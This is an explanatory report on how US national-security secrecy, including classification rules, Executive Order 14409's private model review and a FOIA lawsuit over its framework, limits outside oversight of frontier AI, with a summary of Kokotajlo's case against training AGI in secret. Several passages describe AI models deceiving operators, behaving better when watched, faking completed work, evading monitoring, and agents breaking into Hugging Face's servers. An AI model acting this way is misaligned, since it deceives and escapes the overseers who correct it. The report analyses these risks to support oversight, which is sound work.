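# How national-security secrecy affects the oversight of frontier AI

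## What is national-security secrecy, and what would it hide about frontier AI?

National-security secrecy means keeping information from the public and most of the government because officials judge that an adversary could use it. In the United States it works mainly through classification, a formal marking that limits access and carries penalties for disclosure. Governments developed this secrecy to protect information about weapons, codes and spies, but they increasingly apply it, or something similar, to frontier AI. Here "frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them.

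Suppose testers working for a US agency find that a developer's unreleased model deceives the people operating it. It reports a task as done when it has done something else, and it behaves better when there are signs that someone is watching. An official marks the result secret, which limits who can learn of it and act on it. The official may have a good reason, since the same report might describe how to draw a dangerous skill out of the model. But a rival lab whose own system has the same fault would want to know, as would a member of Congress drafting a law on AI, and neither would now hear of it through ordinary channels.

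### How classification works

Presidents, more than Congress, set the rules for classifying information. *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which President Obama signed and which appears to be still in force in late 2026, lets an official classify information only if four conditions are met. The official must have the authority to classify. The government must own or control the information, or it must have been produced by or for the government. The information must concern one of eight subjects, including weapons systems, intelligence methods, technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. Finally, the official must judge that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe the damage.

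The classification level depends on how severe that damage would be. "Confidential" requires damage, "Secret" serious damage, and "Top Secret" exceptionally grave damage. An official with significant doubt about whether to classify information should leave it unclassified, and one with significant doubt about the level should choose the lower one.

Only the president, the vice president, agency heads, other officials whom the president designates, and people with a written delegation may make the original decision to classify information. Far more people apply that decision to new documents, because anyone who summarises or quotes a classified document must carry over its marking and needs no classification authority to do so. One decision about the deception test would therefore spread to the relevant passages of every briefing and later study that drew on it. The marking has an end date,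 which is ten years away by default and up to 25 if the official thinks the information will stay sensitive. Even ten years is a long time in AI, where developers replace their leading models within months.

To see the result, a person needs a clearance (an agency's finding that they are eligible for access), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know", meaning that their work requires the information. A clearance alone gives access to very little. Hathaway's 2021 law review article, *Secrecy's End*, reports that about 4.2 million Americans had clearances in 2019, about 1.4 million of them at the Top Secret level. Almost none of them would have had a need to know about a test on an AI model.

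Agencies can restrict access to secret information even further. Compartmentalisation means dividing the information so that each cleared person sees only the part needed for the job. For example, one engineer might see the model's scores on hacking tasks while another reads the transcripts in which it lied, and neither puts the two together. Special access programmes are stricter still, and only a few senior officials may create them. Unless a statute requires the programme, they must first find that the threat to the information, or its vulnerability, is exceptional and that the ordinary rules for its level would not protect it. The number of people with access is supposed to stay "reasonably small". In the most sensitive programmes, an agency head can deny access to everyone except the director at the Information Security Oversight Office, the National Archives body that polices the secrecy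 system.

The order also contains protections against misuse that are good on paper. Officials may not classify information to conceal lawbreaking or error, or to spare an organisation embarrassment, nor may they classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. Someone who lawfully holds information and thinks its classification is improper may challenge it without retribution and appeal to a panel of senior officials. But people without lawful access to the information cannot bring such a challenge, and the panel's members all come from the executive branch.

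The courts have not filled the gap either, at least in criminal cases. Prosecutors mainly charge leakers under the Espionage Act of 1917, which is older than the classification system and punishes the disclosure of information "relating to the national defense", whether or not it is marked as classified. Hathaway found that no court hearing a prosecution under the Act had examined whether a marking was justified. An engineer who gave the deception result to a newspaper could not rely on the defense that the official should never have classified it.

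Whether the government can classify a finding depends largely on who ran the test. If the developer's staff found the same deception in its model while working only for the company, the government would neither own the finding nor have commissioned it, so no official could classify it under the order. If they did the work under a government contract, an official could classify it. It is less clear whether a report that a company hands over voluntarily comes under government "control". Contractors, licensees and grantees who think something they produced should be classified must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which then has 30 days to decide.

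### Two laws that reach private work

Two federal laws can make a private person's work secret even if the government had no part in it. The older is the Atomic Energy Act, passed in 1946 and rewritten in 1954, whose "born secret" rule applies to Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* definition covers information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. Unlike ordinary information, which is open until an official classifies it, Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever thought of it.

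The best-known test of the rule came in 1979, when *The Progressive* magazine planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked this out from interviews and public sources. The government conceded that the underlying science was public but argued that combining it in one article was dangerous. A federal judge, with some apprehension, temporarily barred the magazine from publishing it. The government later dropped the case as moot. As *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out, the Supreme Court therefore never decided whether the rule violates the First Amendment's protection of speech.

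Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the rule could apply to an AI model. A model that gave a user working instructions for a bomb might be communicating Restricted Data, even if it had assembled them from public sources, much as Morland did. They also argue that if anyone can download a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a user can retrieve nuclear secrets from them, the weights themselves, or some part of them, might count as born secret. A company that keeps its weights private and filters the model's outputs would be in a better position, since perhaps only the outputs would fall under the Act.

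This argument relies on an analogy to one preliminary order. Zhang and Henderson accept that the order binds no other court, and they report no case in which the government has used the Act against a model. In the closest example on record, Anthropic cooperated with the government. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the Energy Department's nuclear specialists began testing Claude 3 Sonnet for weapons knowledge in April 2024, and Anthropic believed that no frontier model had been used in a top secret environment before.

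The born-secret rule mostly does not apply to the deception case. A finding that a model lies to its operators contains no nuclear data, and Congress would have to pass a new law to make AI research in general born secret.

The other law, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, requires the patent office to issue a secrecy order when the head of an interested agency believes that publishing an invention would harm national security. According to *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice from the US Patent and Trademark Office, the office neither publishes the application nor grants the patent while the order is in force, and the inventor may not reveal the invention to anyone without permission. An order runs for a year, and an agency can have it renewed year after year. The applicant may petition to have it lifted, but the defence agency concerned decides the petition.

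New invention secrecy orders rose from 45 in the 2020 fiscal year to 356 in 2024, and 6,471 orders were in force at the end of that year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, a table of patent office figures. Most orders concern work that the government paid for or took part in. Over those five years, private inventors received only 76 of the 674 new orders, and none in 2024.

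Outsiders cannot tell whether any of these orders has covered AI. The figures do not break the orders down by technology, and agencies had not released their criteria when the Federation of American Scientists (2018) looked into them. The law probably matters less for frontier AI than its wording suggests. It takes effect only when someone applies for a patent, and a company that prefers to keep a training method to itself will not apply. The law is also unlikely to cover test results, which are hardly inventions.

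So, as far as the public record shows, neither law has been used to hide anything about a frontier model, but people do treat them as templates. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists both among the precedents worth studying for controlling dangerous AI research.

### Other reasons a finding stays hidden

People often use "secrecy" for four different things, and formal classification is only one of them.

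Officials also withhold information that nobody has classified. An agency can leave a test report in draft, or promise the developer to keep the results confidential. No official then has to describe the damage disclosure would cause or set a date for the secrecy to end. An outsider can request the report under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if the agency refuses, but has to know roughly what to ask for. In one respect this is harder to challenge than classification, because there may be no decision to challenge.

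Trade secrecy also hides information about frontier AI, so national security doesn't explain all of the industry's silence. Companies keep their methods and internal test results secret because rivals would profit from them, and they enforce this with contracts and the threat of lawsuits. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that insights into training algorithms increasingly go unpublished for commercial reasons. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets, so a company's claim to secrecy can still apply to documents held by an agency. If the developer in the invented case had run the deception test itself, trade secrecy alone could have kept the result hidden.

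Security measures, such as locking down model weights, differ from secrecy because they can protect a model without hiding facts about it. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so developers have good reason to guard them with restricted networks and a short list of people allowed access. But an overseer can learn that a model deceived its operators without having a copy of the weights, and a company could secure its weights while publishing every test it ran. Some tests do require direct work on the weights, and tight security slows them, but the developer can let testers work inside its secure environment. Classification, official withholding and trade secrecy all keep information from outsiders, including overseers unless someone makes an exception for them.

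Algorithmic secrets don't fall clearly on either side of this line. A method for training a powerful model cheaply may fit in a few pages, so protecting it means limiting what researchers publish as well as securing computers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats protecting algorithmic secrets as a separate problem from securing model weights, and probably the more neglected of the two.

Treating a matter as one of national security, which this account calls security framing, often tips officials towards withholding information. It justifies secrecy and discretion even where nothing is formally classified. Security scholars call this "securitisation". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a 2026 commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, uses the term to mean recasting an issue as a threat so urgent that it justifies exceptional measures and a narrower circle of decision-makers.

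In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the US government renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These are the standard example of a move from safety towards security, and RUSI reads both that way. The American name contains neither word, so the centre's mandate, which the government reoriented around national security, is better evidence there. A new name doesn't classify any information, and on its own it is weak evidence that the public will learn less. RUSI accepts that frontier AI warrants security attention in some respects, but objects that a small group increasingly decides, out of public view, who may use the models and on what terms. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, even the threshold for early government access is classified.

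### What overseers would be looking for

Two dangers make it important that someone outside the group in charge can find out what is going on.

One problem that secrecy could hide is misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. It can happen because developers train a model by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than writing its aims in directly, so the model may learn something different from what they had in mind. For example, a model rewarded for passing checks might learn to look as if it had done the work without doing it. A capable enough model could behave well whenever it seemed to be under test. The evidence of misalignment would then be in transcripts and test records that few people have, and those people may misread them.

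The other risk is power concentration, in which a small group uses AI to gain control that others can no longer check. Seizing or abusing power has usually required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and clerks, any of whom could refuse or expose the plan. If AI systems did their work, the group would no longer need them. Unlike evidence of misalignment, the evidence here would be about who can give the system orders and what they have used it for, which the people in charge would already know. If a model is misaligned, they may badly want to know the truth but lack a second opinion, whereas a group seizing power has strong reason to keep others from learning it.

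An oversight channel is a way for someone outside the group in charge to learn of a problem and act on it. This report considers four. Outside testing lets people who do not work for the developer examine the model. Published findings let any competent reader check a claim or notice what is missing from it. Whistleblowing lets insiders report wrongdoing or danger to someone who can respond. Public institutions, chiefly Congress, the courts and the press, can demand answers, and Congress and the courts can compel them.

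Secrecy rules still allow some people and bodies, called cleared overseers, to see classified information so that they can check those who hold it. They include an agency's inspector general and the intelligence committees of Congress. In the invented case, they could lawfully read the deception result and press the agency or the developer about it. But they would first have to learn that the result existed, and they would need enough technical help from people with clearances to understand it.

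## How much of the oversight of frontier AI is secret today?

The US government now examines some AI models before their release, mostly out of public view, though it's unclear how much of this work is formally classified. The reviews are based on a short public order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The test that decides which models fall under the order is classified, and officials have refused to publish the document that explains how the review works. State and European laws, by contrast, require developers to disclose some of what they know about their models' dangers, but these laws also allow some secrecy.

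### What Executive Order 14409 set up

The full text of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is public in the Federal Register. Section 3 gave three agencies 60 days to set up a review of unreleased models: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. They were required only to consult the standards institute that houses the government's civilian AI testing centre. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the administration had already removed a third of CISA's workforce, including almost everyone in its top career posts.

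The review begins with a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for scoring models, which the agencies must keep classified. It measures "advanced cyber capabilities", roughly the skill of breaking into computer systems, and the agencies use it to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials choose who learns the result.

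This threshold concerns only hacking. A model that deceived its operators but was poor at hacking would fall below it, however worrying the deception. Testers with access to a covered model could still look for misalignment, but section 3 doesn't require them to. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) interprets the order as continuing a shift away from safety, such as giving models human values, and towards security, such as protecting them from cyberattack.

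The rest of the review is a "voluntary framework", which the agencies had to design with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. Under the order, this period ends when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". That may be earlier than the public release, which news reports often describe as the end of the period.

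Government access comes with conditions on confidentiality, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Some of these protect the developer's commercial secrets from government staff, so an outsider who asks for a test result may face both trade secrecy and national-security secrecy.

The developer and the government then jointly choose the trusted partners, which are organisations that receive a covered model early. The stated aim of this early access is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Neither the developer nor the government has to disclose the partners' names or the reasons for choosing them.

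Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so a developer can decline the review and release its model anyway. The Congressional Research Service points out that this leaves a gap if a major developer does not take part. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a company or a member of the public could not sue merely because officials had ignored its terms.

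### The June order against Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed this voluntary scheme, the government used a compulsory power, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government. On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, issued a directive to Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic suspended worldwide access to the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The complaint says the bureau had never before used this export-control authority to control access to an AI model.

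Mythos 5 became available again first to a limited set of "trusted partners". Government agencies had picked these partners but did not name them or explain the choice. The bureau lifted all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days.

Much more is publicly known about the effect of this directive than about the grounds for it. Protect Democracy identifies the kind of legal authority involved but doesn't identify any finding about the models that would justify using it. The Congressional Research Service mentions in passing that the government made Anthropic suspend a model "showing advanced cyber capabilities". Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government worked with the company to strengthen security before the models returned. Together these accounts suggest that officials feared the models could be used for hacking.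 They don't explain why the danger called for a worldwide shutdown within 90 minutes, or what had changed by the end of the month.

Litigation might reveal more. Legion LegalTech, which makes AI litigation software for attorneys, sued the government on 23 June. But the bureau lifted the controls a week later, so a court could find that there is nothing left to decide, as happened in the *Progressive* case.

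Around the same time, OpenAI agreed, at the government's request, to limit its forthcoming models to government-vetted partners. It did so without any public order, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter of 18 June 2026 called the pattern a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

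These events cast doubt on how voluntary the review is. A developer that declined it would break no rule, but would know how quickly the government could take a model off the market. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime". His claim goes further than the public evidence, since nobody has shown that officials threatened a company for staying out. Even without a threat, a company might reasonably take part to avoid the risk of government retaliation.

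### The framework that stayed private

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework had been ready by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day officials went through the framework with a larger group in Washington. Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those present, and says it was unclear whether the framework was final. The government has since dated its copy 31 July, which supports the official's account.

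What outsiders know of the contents comes mainly from people briefed on these meetings, who spoke to reporters anonymously. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the most detail:

- The framework covers closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks. It doesn't clearly define either condition.
- It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and it disclaims any restriction on them after release.
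- During the 30 days, the model sits in a high-security environment, only some employees can use it, and detailed logs record who does.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, with no single office in charge.

Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to hand over versions close to the public release instead of early ones. This makes sense if the aim is to learn what customers will receive, but the government may then learn little about how a model behaves earlier in development, when the developer may already be using it internally.

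The limit on employee access is a normal security measure. But if it applies to the developer's own staff, as Protect Democracy reads the reports, fewer people inside the company could notice a problem with the model in the month before release.

Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that officials told the invited firms they would not publish the framework but planned a public event to promote it. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still confidential. Neither the government nor a developer has to release the results of a review or even confirm that one took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to mention it. Nobody outside the process can check his description of it as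 "productive".

### The lawsuit and the 30 withheld records

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. It also asked who was taking part and what legal authority the government relied on, and requested the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies share and fix software vulnerabilities, launched in July under another section of the order. The group sought the terms and the criteria for giving or refusing access, but not the classified benchmark or threshold.

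Only the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office that coordinates cyber policy, addressed the substance of the request within the legal deadline. It said it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. On 1 September Protect Democracy sued all four agencies and asked the court to order disclosure by the end of the month. It argued that delay would make the information less useful, since new models were going through the review every few weeks and Congress would soon have to vote on the legal protections that GOLD EAGLE relies on.

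The two sides reached an agreement in September, but on 30 October the government refused to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on the small AI news site Bot Mutiny, gives the fullest account of the refusal and goes through the government's letter and its index of withheld records. The government found 30 records totaling 60 pages. It withheld every page and claimed it could not separate out any part for release.

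One record is the framework, a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another is a seven-page draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May. The other 28 are emails, and one letter from the Commerce Department, telling AI labs which trusted partners could have a covered model before release. None of the records appears to contain the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

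The messages about trusted partners listed in the index run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners more than a month before they finished the framework meant to govern the choice. The government says it drew the partners from confidential customer lists, which suggests that developers proposed their own customers and officials approved or rejected them. The index doesn't show how many they rejected, or why.

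The government relied on four of the Act's nine exemptions:

- **Exemption 1** protects information that officials have properly classified under an executive order. The government claimed it for the framework and the partner messages.
- **Exemption 3** protects information that another law makes confidential. The government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for the same records. That law shields cyber threat indicators and defensive measures that companies share with the government. A set of rules that officials wrote for companies doesn't obviously qualify.
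- **Exemption 4** protects trade secrets and confidential business information that the government received from outside. It covers only the partner messages here, and it probably fits them best, since companies commonly treat customer lists as confidential.
- **Exemption 5** protects privileged government documents. The government claimed it for the framework and the draft order, citing the privileges for presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice.

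The last exemption does not fit the framework well. The privilege for deliberation protects the discussion that precedes a decision. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court distinguished this discussion from an agency's "working law", the rules it has adopted, which the agency can't withhold in the same way. Officials had also gone through the framework with outside companies, which usually weakens a claim that a document is internal. The presidential privilege is broader and can protect a final document, so the government may be relying mostly on that.

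The government has a stronger case for withholding the draft order, which records discussion with government lawyers about legal authority. But this was the only record it identified when asked about legal authority. The signed order cites only the president's powers under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States". So the public can read the order but not the legal reasoning behind it.

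A court doesn't have to accept any of these claims. In another case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado said that judges consider the matter afresh, read the exemptions narrowly and expect the agency to justify what it withholds. When Bot Mutiny published its account on 6 November, it had found no ruling on the October claims.

### Was the framework classified all along?

The national-security exemption was a surprise because several news reports and the lawsuit had treated the framework as unclassified. They relied partly on a 3 August remark by an unnamed White House official, first reported by Axios, that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone".

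Protect Democracy slightly overstates that remark when it calls it an acknowledgment that the framework is not classified. The official spoke only of "things" and did not name the framework. The context does point to the framework, since the same official had told Axios that it was complete, and Axios had just explained that the order makes the benchmark classified but contains no similar instruction for the framework. In a separate memorandum, Protect Democracy more carefully says only that the framework "appears to be unclassified".

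The October claim comes from a formal letter, so it deserves more weight as a statement of the government's position, though the details here are second-hand. Bot Mutiny quotes the government as writing that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". This wording matches none of the three classification levels, since Secret requires "serious" damage and Top Secret requires "exceptionally grave" damage. The mismatch may just be loose drafting.

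Both statements could be true. The official may have meant other material. The framework may contain a classified passage, perhaps about the threshold, although this would not explain why the government could release nothing. Or an official may have classified the document after 3 August. Executive Order 13526 permits this even after someone has requested a document, if officials consider each document separately and a senior official takes part in or directs the decision.

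The August briefing is better evidence than the remark, because officials went through the framework with staff from a range of companies. Either those people had clearances and a need to know, or they saw a version without the classified parts, or the framework wasn't classified at the time. Knowing who made the classification decision and when would largely settle the question.

The government claimed in October that the framework was classified, but there is no proof that it had earlier called the same document unclassified. The table shows how its position changed.

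| Information | Early August 2026 | After the letter of 30 October |
|---|---|---|
| Text of Executive Order 14409 | Public | Public |
| Cyber benchmark and threshold | Classified | Classified |
| Text of the framework | Withheld, apparently unclassified | Withheld, with a claim that it is classified |
| Names of trusted partners | Withheld | Withheld, with claims that they are classified and commercially confidential |
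| Legal reasoning behind the framework | Not published | Withheld as privileged, with no claim that it is classified |
| Results of a review, and whether one happened | No duty to publish | No duty to publish |

### The Super Intelligence Force

In autumn 2026 Trump gave the country's intelligence agencies a larger role by creating a Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI. The director of national intelligence, who oversees those agencies, chairs the force. Its 120-day deadline should fall early in 2027. N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, a Spanish-language version of an Associated Press report, carried a White House statement that Trump had formally established the force. He had also asked his council of science and technology advisers for a report on risks.

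The force could publish an unclassified report even though an intelligence chief chairs it. Intelligence agencies already publish an unclassified assessment of threats to the country every year. But the director's staff work mainly with classified material, and any summary of it carries the same markings. If the force draws on intelligence about foreign AI programmes, its conclusions about American models could end up in the same classified document as that intelligence, unless someone writes a separate public version.

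### What developers must still disclose

Federal secrecy doesn't stop developers from publishing their own findings about their models, and some laws now require them to. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. These are chiefly risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. When these developers release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

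Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer that does so must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and must keep the full version for five years. This is better than a blanket refusal because readers at least learn that something is missing. But the developer first decides what national security requires, and it can redact material that no official has classified.

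SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher, but the law excludes deception in a test designed to bring it out. The earlier hypothetical case, in which government testers catch a model deceiving its operators, might therefore never count as an incident. The public can't use California's public-records law to get the incident reports that developers do submit.

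New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to the California law, and its redaction rule is similar. But its deadline for reporting a safety incident is much shorter, at 72 hours.

The European Union's AI Act relies more on disclosure to the regulator than to the public. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, which must keep trade secrets and other sensitive information confidential. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories must also give the AI Office a detailed report on each model, with no redactions except those required by national-security laws that apply to them. So if US officials classified a finding about an American model, the AI Office might not see it.

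The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a government or a company runs them. Because the use must be exclusive, a company's commercial model is still covered if the company also sells it to an intelligence agency, but a version built only for that agency is exempt.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a human-rights treaty that opened for signature in 2024, has a wider exclusion. Countries need not apply the treaty to activities "related to" protecting their national-security interests, though they must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence at all. A government could argue that much frontier AI work is related to national security, and the treaty largely leaves that judgment to the government.

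Companies sometimes disclose more than the government does. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About six weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and two independent evaluation groups published their own analysis the same day. Protect Democracy cites this as evidence that detailed disclosure about a dangerous failure is possible. That's a fair point, although a company can choose which incidents to disclose this way.

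### Why keep it secret?

The White House has given few reasons for keeping the framework private, and it did not answer when Semafor asked why. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, the White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that tests related to national security could contain classified information.

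There is a good case for keeping the tests themselves secret. If the benchmark were public, developers could train a model on its tasks, deliberately or by accident, and the score would no longer be a reliable measure of its abilities. The tasks might also reveal unpatched software flaws. A public threshold would help a developer tune a model to score just below it, and would show foreign governments which skills American officials can measure and which they fear. A list of trusted partners could also be of some use to spies, since each partner is another place where they could steal a powerful model.

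A columnist at Semafor writes that the review may be useful mainly because it gives the government early knowledge of what is coming. That knowledge could help it attack and defend computer systems, work a government would want to keep private. He also thinks people shouldn't assume that much is hidden in the framework, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. He may be right, but publishing a thin framework would presumably do little harm to security, and the government cannot lawfully classify information to avoid embarrassment.

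The critics mostly object to the secrecy of the rules, not of the tests. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, argued that the most important technology in the world can't be left to "secret, voluntary rules". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) quotes a similar complaint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stronger federal rules: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

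Secrecy could also make the review less effective. Semafor reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefing may not volunteer because they know too little about what volunteering involves. After the Hugging Face attack, outside evaluators had no way to know whether the government tests for that kind of failure, so they might duplicate its work or leave a gap that each side assumes the other has covered.

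The secrecy also raises a worry about favouritism. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, written for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) accuses the administration of using its regulatory power to play companies off against one another, and of retaliating against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology. Protect Democracy is a party to the lawsuit, and nothing public shows that officials chose any trusted partner as a favour. But early access to a leading model is worth money, and because the names, criteria and rejections are all withheld, outsiders can't tell whether officials chose a partner for its security needs or its connections.

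## Why would one cause weaken several checks at once?

Outside testing, published findings, whistleblowing and public institutions all act as checks on frontier AI, and all depend on information getting out of the group in charge. A single decision to keep something secret can therefore weaken all four, so one check may not make up for the failure of another. How much this matters depends on how far the checks rely on one another and on how much companies would hide anyway.

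### The argument against training AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of this argument in April 2025. He runs a group that writes detailed forecasts of AI development, and his essay is the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. His premises run roughly as follows:

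1. There is a good chance that someone will train AGI before the end of the decade.
2. By default, its existence will stay secret for some months. Kokotajlo guessed that developers typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they first had it. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer while they use the system to automate their own research, because they will fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a shutdown.
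3. The secret will be easier to keep than earlier ones, since AGI can do research that would otherwise need many people.
4. Only a few dozen people will therefore be responsible for working out whether the system is aligned. A similarly small group of company leaders and selected officials will read their reports and decide which concerns to take seriously.

The project's leaders include officials in the group because an employee might otherwise tell the president what they were doing, and he might shut the project down. If the leaders went to him first and asked for help with security, he would probably see that employee as a traitor. The White House would also hesitate to bring in many outside experts, because each of them could leak information. In Kokotajlo's account, then, the same worry about security weakens both whistleblowing and outside testing.

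He thinks the most likely result is a superhuman system that is misaligned while the people in charge believe it is aligned. Some alignment failures lead a system to stop people from noticing and fixing them, and he expects rushed development to produce at least a few of these. Once AI systems are more capable than people and have wide access and responsibilities, one such failure could be catastrophic. He gives rough odds for different kinds of misalignment, but they are hard to use because they add up to 95% and their labels don't match his own list.

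Even if the system turned out to be aligned, the same few people would have unprecedented power. They could use it to take over the government, but Kokotajlo also worries about lesser abuses. For example, leaders who had taken reckless risks might fear a trial if they gave up control, and ask their AI how to avoid one.

The argument is stronger because it doesn't require anyone in the group to be malicious. It only requires that the group be small and that its members have reasons to believe their own decisions were sound.

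The private reviews under Executive Order 14409 fit part of this prediction, in a milder form. But OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders could examine it. There is also no public evidence that any company is hiding AGI.

### What Kokotajlo changed his mind about

Kokotajlo used to think openness about AGI was bad for humanity because it would cause an intense race, which someone would win by cutting corners on safety or by using AGI aggressively to seize power. He now thinks the race is largely happening anyway, and that rivals will go about as fast as they can whether or not anyone announces a milestone. He also expects the Chinese government to find out even if the American public doesn't, much as the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. If he is right, secrecy mostly keeps information from overseers.

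He also says he didn't take concentration of power seriously enough. He had thought the best protection was for good people to get to AGI first, but now thinks even good people would be tempted to abuse their position.

His third change concerns openness itself, which he says he had thought about too simply. At one extreme a developer publishes its weights and code, and at the other almost nobody outside the project knows what it has built. He now supports a position between them. Terrorists would not get the weights, but the public would know what the latest systems can do and could criticise the people making the hard decisions. Scientists could study the latest models and dispute the developer's safety case, a document that argues from evidence that a system is safe enough. His suggested commitments and rules include:

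- Once its models reach a set score on certain tests, a developer publishes its best internal results.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers get online access, under heavy monitoring, to every model that the developer still uses internally.
- The developer publishes its safety case, keeps it up to date and invites comments.
- Employees can criticise the safety case in public without getting the company's approval first.

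These proposals roughly cover the four oversight channels. Outsiders would test the models, developers would publish findings, employees could speak, and public institutions would have information to act on. The same small group would still make the decisions, but Kokotajlo guesses that 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower would go into examining the safety cases and looking for misalignment. He says he isn't confident in his overall view, and is even less confident in the particular policies.

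In 2025 he argued only that openness wouldn't make the AI race much worse. He has since written a policy roadmap, *AI 2040*, with many co-authors. In it, according to Lawfare, the United States and China are extremely open about AI research to prevent a race.

### Would openness make the race worse?

Readers on the forum LessWrong challenged this part of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. One commenter accepted that China might find out anyway, but doubted that American companies spy on one another as effectively as the Soviets spied on the bomb project. Openness could show a company's domestic rivals which research direction works and help them raise money. It could also let them train models on the leading model's outputs, a technique called distillation. The commenter thought the disagreement might mainly be about how much openness would speed up these rivals.

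A reply argued that the better question was how an industry-wide rule would affect spending on safety. A company with a larger lead might spend more on safety, but openness could also bring in people from outside the industry. It added that insiders and investors probably already know roughly what is happening, whereas outsiders can dismiss it as hype until a credible source confirms it. This is a good point about oversight, because a rumour that may be enough for a competitor is rarely enough for a court or a congressional committee.

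A commenter also suggested that openness might hurt careful companies most, if the companies that guard their secrets best also spend the most on safety. But the commenter didn't think this argument was very strong, and agreed that transparency would probably increase safety spending.

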